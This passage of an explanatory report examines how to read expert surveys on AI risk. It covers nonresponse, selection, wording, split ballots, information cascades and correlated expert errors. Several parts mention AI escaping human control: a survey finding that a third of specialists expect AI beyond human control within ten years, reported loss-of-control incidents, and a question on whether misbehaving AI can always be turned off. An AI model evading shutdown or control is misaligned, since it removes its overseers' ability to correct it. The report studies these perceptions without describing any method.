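The bounds are deliberately extreme, since it is hard to believe that every nonrespondent opposed risk assessment when only one of the 51 respondents failed to support it. They are still useful because a conclusion that holds across the whole range doesn't depend on how nonrespondents would have answered. In the 2023 survey, the bounds are enough to show that most of the invited experts support risk assessment, but not that nearly all of them do. A practice needs support from 47 of the 51 respondents, or 92%, to guarantee a majority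 of the 92 invitees. The average practice had 85% support, so a majority among invitees is likely but not certain.

The bottom row comes from the UCL survey, where the usual margin of error would be very misleading. With 3,718 written answers, chance alone would move the 3% figure by only about half a percentage point in either direction, but the response rate is a much bigger source of doubt. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 surveys that people started. People completed 5,318 of these, and the team analysed 4,260, or 4.3% of the people emailed. About 540 of these respondents left the question about their greatest worry blank.

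More moderate assumptions narrow the range considerably. If people whose greatest worry was existential risk were half as likely as others to write an answer, their true share would be about 6%, and if they were a fifth as likely, about 13%. Even then, most AI researchers would have named a different worry, so the UCL finding is much firmer than its worst-case bounds imply. Organisers can get some evidence about which assumption is realistic by comparing people who answered at once with those who answered only after a reminder, since late repliers may resemble people who never reply.

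### Choosing what to rate

Respondents may still choose which questions to answer. In the IAPS survey, they did this by picking the fields they knew.

The effect in the joining example also applies here, on a smaller scale. Suppose 20 of 100 experts would rate an area's importance 5 out of 5 and the other 80 would rate it 2, for an average of 2.6. If the 20 enthusiasts are ten times as likely as the others to choose the area as their field, and so rate it, the published average is about 4.1. A second area that everyone would rate 3.5 then ranks below the first, even though the full group considers it more important on average.

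The effect does not always favour the specialists' own subject. Deep-learning theorists, for example, gave their own areas low marks. Organisers could measure the effect by asking every respondent to rate a few randomly chosen areas outside their field. They could then compare the specialists' ratings with everyone else's, although they would still have to decide whose ratings deserved more weight.

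### Comparing populations

Several recent surveys reached people well outside the AI safety field. They asked different questions, so the differences between their results can't be treated as a measure of selection.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about how AI would affect the global order by 2035 and published the results in July 2026. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI. The experts' main concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture by AI companies. These answers don't show whether the experts think an AI takeover is likely.

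The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked questions closer to those that safety practitioners usually answer. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 40% of the national security specialists surveyed saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths by 2050. A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. They answered before the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, which might have raised both figures.

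*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems.

| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers, mid-2024 | The one thing about AI that most worried them, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
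| Mostly academic machine-learning researchers, published 2025 | Whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
| US national security specialists, spring 2026 | The chance of an AI catastrophe with at least ten million deaths by 2050 | 40% said at least 5% |
| Foreign policy experts, published July 2026 | What would most probably trigger a change in AI governance | More than 70% said a serious AI accident |
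| AI researchers, reported November 2026 | The pace of frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping |

The UCL result is the easiest to misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It is good evidence that existential risk was not foremost in most researchers' minds in 2024, but a person who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The team also counted worries about keeping AI under control and aligned with human values separately, at another 4%, and some answers about malicious use concerned armed forces. The AI Impacts survey also drew on a broad group of published AI researchers, and according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, roughly 40% of its respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more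 than a 10% chance. The difference in questions therefore probably explains more of the gap between 3% and 40% than the difference in respondents does.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation team wrote that the value of the answers lay in showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not in predicting what will happen.

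IST's result and the summit attendees' median risk of 25% are not directly comparable, though both are probabilities. IST's median was below 5%, since 60% of its respondents gave less than that. But IST asked about ten million deaths by 2050, while the summit attendees were judging extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Humanity could lose power without ten million people dying, and the reverse is also possible. The specialists were also a selected group. Tkeshelashvili reports that 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and that 47% had experience in the US defence department. Officials who had never dealt with AI might have answered quite differently.

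The November majority is hard to interpret without knowing whom the organisers invited and how many replied, and a ministry should find out both before citing it. It would be remarkable if half of a random sample of AI authors gave that answer, but not if the respondents had answered a campaign group's open appeal. Wording matters too. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of the UCL respondents said AI should not be developed as fast as possible, and 29% said it should. Someone content with the present speed could reject "as fast as possible" without wanting a slowdown, so this was a weaker position than the one in November, yet a smaller share of respondents took it. Researchers may have become more cautious between 2024 and 2026, or the later survey may have reached more cautious researchers. Finding out which would require asking the same question again with the same kind of list.

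### Do company employees answer differently?

In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents from AGI companies agreed with the proposed practices more, on average, than those from academia or civil society, although a policymaker might expect company staff to resist new obligations. Inviting more company staff would have produced even higher support.

The finding has several plausible explanations. Company staff may know from experience that the practices are workable. They may also be comfortable with rules that their employers already follow and that would cost smaller competitors more. Or the company experts on the list may have come mainly from safety and policy teams, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what engineers at the same companies think.

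Field's survey gives some reason to take that last possibility seriously. Its industry respondents, whose averages are consistent with a group of 14 people, were the most inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The survey defined "industry" as engineers and researchers in AI or related fields at any company, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they mean that a ministry cannot predict the views of "industry" without specifying which part of it.

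Employees of the most advanced companies may differ from academics for other reasons too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a divide between researchers at frontier companies and academics, based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Twenty-five interviews can reveal such a divide and the reasoning behind it, but they are too few to measure its size.

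Petitions show the minimum number of people willing to support a request publicly, but not what percentage agree with it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the text. Someone could also support developing these tools without wanting to slow down now.

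### Knowledge or prior conviction?

Safety practitioners have a good reply to the objection that their field selects for people who are already worried about AI. Those people may have joined because they studied the problem and understood something that others missed. Seismologists worry more about earthquakes than most people do, and nobody proposes correcting their estimates by averaging them with the public's.

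In the joining example, selection explains why the two groups disagree, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth. If the true risk is 30%, the field's average of 16% is much closer than the wider group's 3.9%. If the true risk is 1%, the field's average is much further away.

Field found a pattern that fits the practitioners' account. The respondents least concerned about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. For instance, 63% of all respondents, and 70% of the academics, had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of the idea, which conflicts with the 37% who, according to the detailed results, knew at least a little about it.)

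However, familiarity can be a result of concern as easily as a cause of it, because worried people read more about what worries them. The survey also measured familiarity by asking people to rate their own knowledge of terms, some of which come from a small community. One was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the idea that AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. People who know a field's vocabulary tend to believe its claims whether or not the claims are true, as with astrology, so a better test would cover things that can be checked, such as how current models behave in experiments. The safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts.

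The groups' answers differ much more on some questions than on others. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. The two groups averaged 2.14 and 2.29, respectively, on whether safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Because there were only seven safety researchers, neither comparison is precise. Still, the pattern suggests that the choice of respondents would change estimates of danger far more than it would change general support for safety work.

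O'Donovan and colleagues start from research in the sociology of technology, which they say predicts that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If so, confident predictions of catastrophe or abundance should come mainly from people who don't do the technical work. Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* build the systems concerned, which doesn't fit the theory well, although their statement also stresses how hard it is to predict the speed of progress.

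Researchers could separate the explanations by recording people's opinions before they join. A fellowship programme could ask all applicants to estimate several risks, then ask them again a year later, including those it rejected. If those who entered the field already gave 30% when they applied, they formed that view before joining. If accepted and rejected applicants started with the same estimates and only the accepted ones changed theirs, something about working in the field changed their minds. Choosing randomly among equally qualified applicants would strengthen the comparison. Even so, new colleagues can change a person's mind through social pressure as well as evidence.

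Field's survey contained a smaller experiment of this type. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If unfamiliarity with the arguments explains low concern, readers of the warnings should change their ratings more than readers of the news article, and those who knew least should change them most. With about 28 people per passage, the experiment could reliably detect only large shifts. It also measured how persuasive the passages were, and a vivid essay can be persuasive even if it is mistaken.

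Near-term predictions would test knowledge more directly. Safety practitioners and equally qualified outsiders could forecast which models would pass a test for dangerous capabilities or try to deceive their testers. If the practitioners consistently scored better, that would show they know something the outsiders do not, at least about existing systems.

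## How much do the wording and the list of options decide?

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, the response scale, the order of the questions or the list of options. Some raise or lower every item by a similar amount, which makes the percentages misleading but leaves the ranking the same. Others change the ranking, and these matter most to a ministry choosing between safeguards.

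### When agreeing costs nothing

In the 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues didn't say how much money, staff or delay any of the 50 practices would involve, and respondents rarely disagreed with any of them.

Two things could have raised agreement. The first is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of objections. The second is that the statements are abstract. A respondent who reads that companies should commission outside audits can picture whatever kind of audit seems sensible, so two people who agree may have incompatible schemes in mind. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), a review commissioned after publication, warns that the items mostly capture agreement in principle, which is hard to interpret as a sign of real-world implementation. For example,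 respondents might not support red teams or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product's release.

Schuett and colleagues also suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, but called the result "a feature, not a bug", since others could work out the details of the practices with broad support. That is a fair defence of using the list as a starting point for drafting standards, but a weaker defence of the ranking, because the wording leaves out costs that differ widely. For example, publishing an AI alignment strategy averaged 1.5 and security that can resist intelligence agencies averaged 1.4, although the first might take a few weeks of staff time and the second could take years of spending.

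A poll of US voters gives a rough idea of how much the format can matter. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that between 82% and 86% of 1,007 likely voters agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under control. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, five of which made voters choose between two positions. The questions also differed in topic, so agreement bias may explain only part of the gap, or none of it. A cleaner test would ask the same people about a statement and its opposite. If 80% agreed that companies should notify governments before releasing a model, and 35% agreed that companies should not have to, at least 15% must have agreed with both.

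Small differences in wording can change how items rank. Schuett and colleagues wrote that companies "should" follow 49 of the practices, but only that they "should consider" giving users access to powerful models through an online interface instead of releasing the models themselves. This item averaged 1.2, and the researchers think it might have scored lower with the standard wording. Unfamiliar terms can also lower an item's score. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, which averaged 1.0, while a similarly phrased statement about security standards averaged 1.5. The researchers concluded that they should have explained the concept more clearly.

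### What the alternative is

Forced choices make respondents give something up, but the result depends on which alternative the organisers offer. In the voter poll, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the data centre with safeguards.

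Voters could produce this result without being confused or inconsistent. A voter who likes safeguards best, a ban second and an unregulated data centre least would support the ban in the first pairing and reject it in the second. Together, the two answers show that voter's order of preference, which an agreement scale might have hidden. But a newspaper could truthfully report either percentage as support for a ban, so a reader who doesn't know what the ban was paired with learns little from it.

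The description of each option matters too. The AI Policy Institute described mandatory standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while its no-regulation option placed all responsibility on users. Voters chose standards by 78% to 8%. Describing the main cost and benefit of both options would probably have narrowed the margin, though a reversal seems very unlikely. Safety practitioners already know these policies, so the descriptions may influence them less.

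Budget questions provide more information than forced choices between two options because respondents must say how much of one thing they would give up for another. An expert who agrees with all 50 practices still has to decide whether to move a million dollars from security to audits. But a budget question needs a list of things to fund, and how organisers divide up that list can affect the totals.

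### Splitting one option into several

Partition dependence is the tendency for a category to receive a larger total when the organisers split it into several options. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated it in 2005 in five studies of how people assign probabilities to a list of events. People's answers leaned towards equal probabilities for all the listed events, so dividing an event into parts raised the total probability they gave it. Fox and Clemen attributed this to people starting with an even split and adjusting it too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

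If people divide a budget in the same way, a simple model shows what happens. Suppose a category has k of the n options on a list, and a respondent would ideally give it a share t of the money. If the respondent puts weight w on the even split, the category receives:

share = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × t

Suppose a funder's ideal budget gives 40% to technical research and 60% to policy work, and suppose w is one half, an invented figure.

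| Options on the list | Technical research | Policy work |
|---|---|---|
| One for each | 45% | 55% |
| Four for technical research, one for policy | 60% | 40% |
| One for technical research, four for policy | 30% | 70% |

Splitting technical research into four options puts that research ahead of policy, even though the funder's opinion is the same in every row. A smaller w would weaken this effect, and w = 0 would remove it.

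Splitting a category into several options has a different effect when respondents pick a few favourites, because the category may get more votes in total while each option gets fewer. The summit survey's four leading options all concerned policy or advocacy, while technical safety research had only one option. If all the attendees had picked three of the 14 options at random, about 21% would have chosen each option. Technical research was chosen by 15%. Vote-splitting can't explain its low rank, because its single option covered the whole field. However, comparing the combined votes for the four policy and advocacy options with that 15% would partly measure how the organisers drew up the list.

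Respondents can't rank an option that isn't on the list. One summit attendee would have made a slowdown or pause in AI development a category of its own and given it "much more". When Schuett and colleagues asked what their survey had left out, respondents suggested another 50 practices, as many as were on the original list. Only two of these suggestions came from more than one person, but the rest may have had wider support, since the other respondents never had the chance to rate them.

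### Similar questions, answers decades apart

The AI Impacts surveys contain some of the best evidence on wording, because respondents randomly receive different versions of many questions. The 2025 journal article *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 edition, which 2,778 researchers answered. Its preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) contains further results.

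| What differed | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | Every task: 50% chance by 2047 | Every occupation: 50% chance by 2116 |
| What respondents had to fill in, for the question about tasks | Years, for given probabilities: 50% chance within 17 years | Probabilities, for given years: 50% chance within 34 years |
| What would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | "Future AI advances": median 5% | Human inability to control future advanced AI: median 10% |
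| Examples of AI safety research | Four examples | The same four plus work on bias: no significant difference |

The 69-year gap in the top row is surprising because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Respondents to both versions were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap in the 2016 edition too, with a 50% chance of full automation of labour put 122 years away, much later than machines doing every task.

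The dates come from averaging many fitted curves, but the gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance of automation was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those asked for probabilities, the median chance of automation within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

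It is less clear that the words "task" and "occupation" are responsible. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could lead them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. The experiment shows that the two blocks of questions produce very different answers, but not which difference between them matters. Researchers could find out by asking about tasks and about occupations, each with and without the preliminary questions,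 and assigning respondents to the four versions at random.

The immediate danger is that a policymaker hears only one of the dates. Adamczewski found evidence that the date for tasks had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations. His alternative combines both into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That prevents people from quoting only one date, but it averages two conflicting answers without resolving the conflict.

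The second row of the table is a cleaner comparison, because the milestone was the same. One possible reason for the difference is that respondents who filled in probabilities saw periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, which may have made 40 years seem like a reasonable time to wait. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Even the later of the two answers, 34 years, was earlier than the 2022 edition's combined forecast of 37 years, so the forecast date depends on the format, but the finding that respondents expected the milestone sooner than in 2022 does not. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in its October 2025 *FAQ*, so the 2023 figures are the latest published.

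The answers to the extinction questions were inconsistent in a different way. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more probable than the whole category. Yet its median and mean were both higher, with the mean at 19.4% against 16.2%. The gap in means is about 2.7 standard errors, and the 2022 edition had a gap in the same direction. Naming a specific route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. AI Impacts is right that every version had a median of at least 5%. This is good evidence that concern is common among these researchers, but much weaker evidence for any exact probability.

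Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme case from another study, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. People who had seen examples of the odds of rare events gave the lower estimates. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. It knows of only one study that has found the effect, and it argues that a person who believes the risk is tiny would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. These objections are reasonable, but AI Impacts could settle the matter by trying the other format on a random part of its own sample.

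### When respondents answer different questions

Respondents can read the same wording in different ways, as with the summit survey's question about resources "on the current margin". Two attendees could agree that preventing a takeover by misaligned AI is vital, already gets the most money and could use more, but that AI-enabled human takeover is more neglected. One imagines a growing budget and answers "more" for both. The other imagines a fixed budget and answers "less" for misaligned AI to free up money for work on human takeover. Their scores for misaligned AI would average zero, close to the actual result of −0.14, although neither thinks the work has become less important.

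This ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the result. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. Different readings of "margin" would produce that pattern only if they happened to correlate with views about timing. The organisers could have removed the ambiguity by telling everyone to assume that the total stayed fixed or grew by a stated amount.

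Precise limits solve that problem, but the ranking then applies to only one decision. The IAPS survey's limits of $10 million and two years penalise research that needs expensive facilities or a decade of work. If a larger budget raised access control's tractability rating from 2.75 to 4 and no other area's ratings changed, access control would score 19.00 and rank sixth instead of 44th. But the limits can't explain every low rank. Research on the geometry of training scored only 2.00 for importance, so even a perfect 5 for tractability would have raised its score only to 10, below access control's 13.06.

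A dispute in late 2025 shows how an ambiguous question can also mislead the people who wrote it. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel of AI experts and other forecasters descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that time. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, but the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

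Readers raised two objections. The first was that the report had left out the words "best matching", which matter because reality might resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without containing everything in it. The second, more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of victory.

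Suppose a panel member sees a 20% chance of rapid progress and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The institute scored answers by squared error, so 26% is this person's best answer. If it had scored them by absolute error, the best answer would have been 10%, the share in the more likely case. Someone who misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress would have answered 20%, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to this misreading.

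The institute accepted both points and corrected the report by early December 2025 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The organisers also defended the question, because they can count the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. They added that their main findings rested on several other questions. Both replies are fair, but a correction can't show what question respondents thought they were answering. Asking for each person's own probability as well as the predicted vote would have kept the forecasts scorable and given readers the number they wanted.

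One reader also objected to the choice of scenarios, because even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Respondents often treat the middle of a range as the normal case, so a range that starts high can pull answers upwards. An organiser replied that some people believed the slow scenario had already arrived. Because respondents disagreed so much about the present, "slow" and "rapid" would have meant different things to them whatever the descriptions said.

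### Measuring the effect with split ballots

In a split ballot, organisers give randomly chosen halves of a sample different wordings. Because chance decides who sees which version, the two halves should hold similar opinions, and any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the wording. The standard error of the difference between two percentages is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

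where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving a certain answer and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the halves. If opinion is evenly divided, a sample of 2,778 can reliably reveal a wording effect of about four percentage points. With the 51 respondents to the 2023 survey, the effect would have to be about 28 points.

Small surveys can still measure an average effect across many items. Schuett and colleagues could have added a sentence about costs to 25 of the 50 statements, chosen at random for each respondent. If individual ratings typically varied by 0.8 points, the estimated average effect of mentioning costs would have a standard error of only about 0.03 points on the scale from −2 to +2. The effect on any single practice would remain very uncertain.

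That average would show how much mentioning costs lowers support, but not whether it changes the ranking. If mentioning costs took 0.3 points off every practice, the order would stay the same. The order would change if audits lost 0.6 points and publishing a strategy lost none, which seems more likely because audits cost more. Similarly, asking for probabilities instead of years could double every forecast without changing which milestone comes first. Softening one statement or splitting one option affects only some items, so it can change the order.

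To test whether wording changes the ranking, organisers can rank the items separately in each half of a split ballot and count how many pairs change places. Some pairs will swap by chance even if the wording is identical, especially when their scores are close. To estimate this baseline, organisers can repeatedly divide respondents who saw the same wording into random groups and count the swaps between them. The groups should be the same size in both comparisons.

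Split ballots are less useful for finding out how respondents interpret a question. If both versions are ambiguous in the same way, the two halves of the sample will give similar answers and the ambiguity will go unnoticed. AI Impacts also asks test respondents to talk through their answers before a survey begins. A few such conversations might have revealed that some LEAP panel members were giving a probability when the institute had asked for a share of votes.

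## How many independent opinions do fifty answers contain?

Fifty people can give the same answer without having reached it separately, and a ministry that treats their answers as 50 independent opinions will be too confident. The effective number of opinions is the number of independent judgments that would be as informative as the answers the ministry has. If respondents tend to be wrong in the same direction, the effective number is smaller than the number of respondents, and often much smaller.

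### Four reasons for agreement

Suppose nearly all of 50 safety practitioners rank outside audits first. They may have seen good evidence, such as audits that caught faults the companies had missed. They may all have read the same influential report. They may be deferring to a respected colleague who favours audits. Or they may be in an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves.

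Good evidence is the most reassuring explanation for agreement, but 50 people who have studied the same five audits know only what those audits can show. If the audits were unusual, all 50 will be wrong. Agreement based on one report is only as reliable as the report, unless some readers checked its reasoning. Deferring to a better-informed colleague can improve every follower's answer, but the followers add no evidence. In a cascade, people do have their own evidence, but the group loses it because they don't act on it.

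Experts can also agree without sharing any sources. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modelled how two experts turn information into estimates, and found that correlation among the pieces of information was central to how closely the experts agreed. For example, one forecaster might follow AI companies' revenue and another their models' test scores. If revenue and test scores rise together, the two forecasts will also rise together.

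### How a line of people settles on the wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of a cascade. Applied to a safeguard, the model has experts announce one after another whether the safeguard works, with both answers equally likely at the outset. Each expert has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Each also hears the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them, and tosses a coin if the two answers seem equally likely.

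The first expert follows her own evidence. The second agrees with her if his evidence points the same way and tosses a coin if it doesn't. That gives three possible results:

| First two verdicts | How it can happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Both have correct evidence (4/9), or only the first does and the coin favours her answer (1/9) | 5/9 |
| Both wrong | Both have misleading evidence (1/9), or only the first does and the coin favours her answer (1/9) | 2/9 |
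| One of each | Their evidence conflicts and the coin favours the second expert's own evidence | 2/9 |

If the first two experts agree, the third should follow them even if her own evidence points the other way. Two matching verdicts are two and a half times as likely to be right as wrong, while her evidence favours the opposite answer by only two to one, so the odds are still five to four that the first two are right. The fourth expert knows that the third would have agreed in any case, so he learns nothing from her verdict and faces the same odds, as does everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third expert is in the same position as the first.

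The line therefore settles on the wrong answer two times in seven, or 29% of the time, however long it is. A single expert would be wrong 33% of the time, so a thousand experts in a line do only slightly better than one. Three experts who voted privately and went with the majority would do better than the thousand, with an error rate of 26%, and fifty would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Because so little evidence supports a cascade, a small amount of new public information can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that if people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, even someone who goes along with the group adds to what everyone knows. Enough contrary evidence will then correct a mistaken group.

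Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model by paying people to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn and knew the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses leaned one way. But participants followed the crowd less reliably than the model predicts. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that they went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own draw contradicted it.

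Goeree and colleagues ran the experiment with lines of 20 and 40 people, and only 25 of 322 lines produced a cascade that lasted to the end. People who broke a cascade had contrary evidence 84% of the time, so the break gave useful information to those who came later. Cascades that reversed went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Real lines of people should therefore do better than the two-in-seven figure suggests. But participants in these experiments did not risk their careers by disagreeing, as a junior researcher who contradicts several well-known colleagues may.

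Survey respondents usually answer separately, without seeing how others have answered, so a cascade cannot form while they fill in the questionnaire. One could have formed earlier, as people in the field published their views one after another. But people often publish their reasons too, and a probability reveals more than a yes or no. If someone lowers her estimate from 30% to 20%, others can see that she has contrary evidence, which a repeated "yes" would hide. Common sources and deference are therefore more likely problems for a survey of safety practitioners than a true cascade.

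### Counting correlated answers

If n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, then

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means that one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. Fifty answers are as informative as about 3.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.3, or about 8.5 if it is 0.1.

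| Correlation between errors | 10 answers | 50 answers | 1,000 answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The formula follows from dividing each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is personal. Averaging many answers cancels out the personal parts but leaves the shared part untouched. If each person's error has variance σ², the error of the average has variance

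rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

The average of m independent answers would have variance σ²/m, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the effective number can approach 1/r but never exceed it. If individual estimates of a probability are typically off by 20 percentage points and the correlation is 0.3, the average of 50 will typically be off by 11.2 points, and the average of a million by 11.0.

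Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits mainly for errors that follow a joint normal distribution, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". The simple formula also requires every pair of people to be equally correlated and everyone to be equally accurate. It applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to rankings. It also leaves out any constant bias, such as the extra error that would result if worried people were more likely to enter the field and their worry were excessive.

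The value of r is usually unknown, and analysts can't estimate it from the survey alone. A shared error moves all the answers together, so it doesn't change how far apart they are. In the example above, an analyst who calculated a standard error from the spread of the 50 answers would get 2.4 points, but the average was typically off by 11.2 points.

Estimating r requires asking the same people many questions with known answers. Broomell and Budescu cite studies in other fields that found high correlations between experts' judgments: 0.60 among 13 managers and salespeople forecasting how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But these are correlations between judgments, and r is the correlation between errors. Experts can agree because they are right, so putting 0.60 into the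 formula, which would reduce 50 answers to 1.6, could be far too pessimistic.

The formula is more useful for deciding whom to invite next. Suppose a survey has 50 respondents, ten from each of five organisations, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within an organisation and 0.05 between organisations. The 50 answers are then worth 5.95 independent ones. Adding ten more people, two from each organisation, raises this to 6.00. Adding one equally accurate outsider, whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 with everyone else's, raises it to 6.11. One outsider with a different background can therefore improve the average more than ten extra people from the same organisations, but an outsider who knows much less about the subject might make it worse.

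### Does hearing other people's answers help?

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people learn one another's estimates. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006, and estimated each answer five times. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing about the others' estimates for the remaining two. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with one another.

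When students saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The group's range also shifted so that the true answer lay nearer its edge, and an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side to be sure of capturing it. The harm was smaller on easier questions. A minister who takes a narrow range of expert answers as a sign of certainty could therefore be seriously misled.

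Farrell (2011) replied in a letter titled *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. The arithmetic supports that title, because the squared error of a group's average always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must also have fallen.

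Suppose the true value is 10 and four people guess 4, 8, 12 and 20, which average 11. After seeing one another's guesses, they answer 10.5, 10.8, 11.2 and 11.5. Each person is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 11 and the true value lies outside the range of answers. Anyone who judges the answers' reliability by how closely they agree would be misled. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) warned of "a collective tunnel vision" in their answer to Farrell.

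Discussing estimates may improve them more than seeing other people's numbers alone. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, gave groups of eight to ten students 90 seconds to exchange estimates and reasons online. Second estimates were significantly more accurate than first ones on 12 of 16 questions, whether the students earned money for their own accuracy or the group's. Students who worked alone did not improve on any question. However, the main comparisons measured individuals' errors, which can shrink when estimates converge even if the group's average gets no more accurate, so the results contradict the Zurich finding about that average less directly than they seem to.

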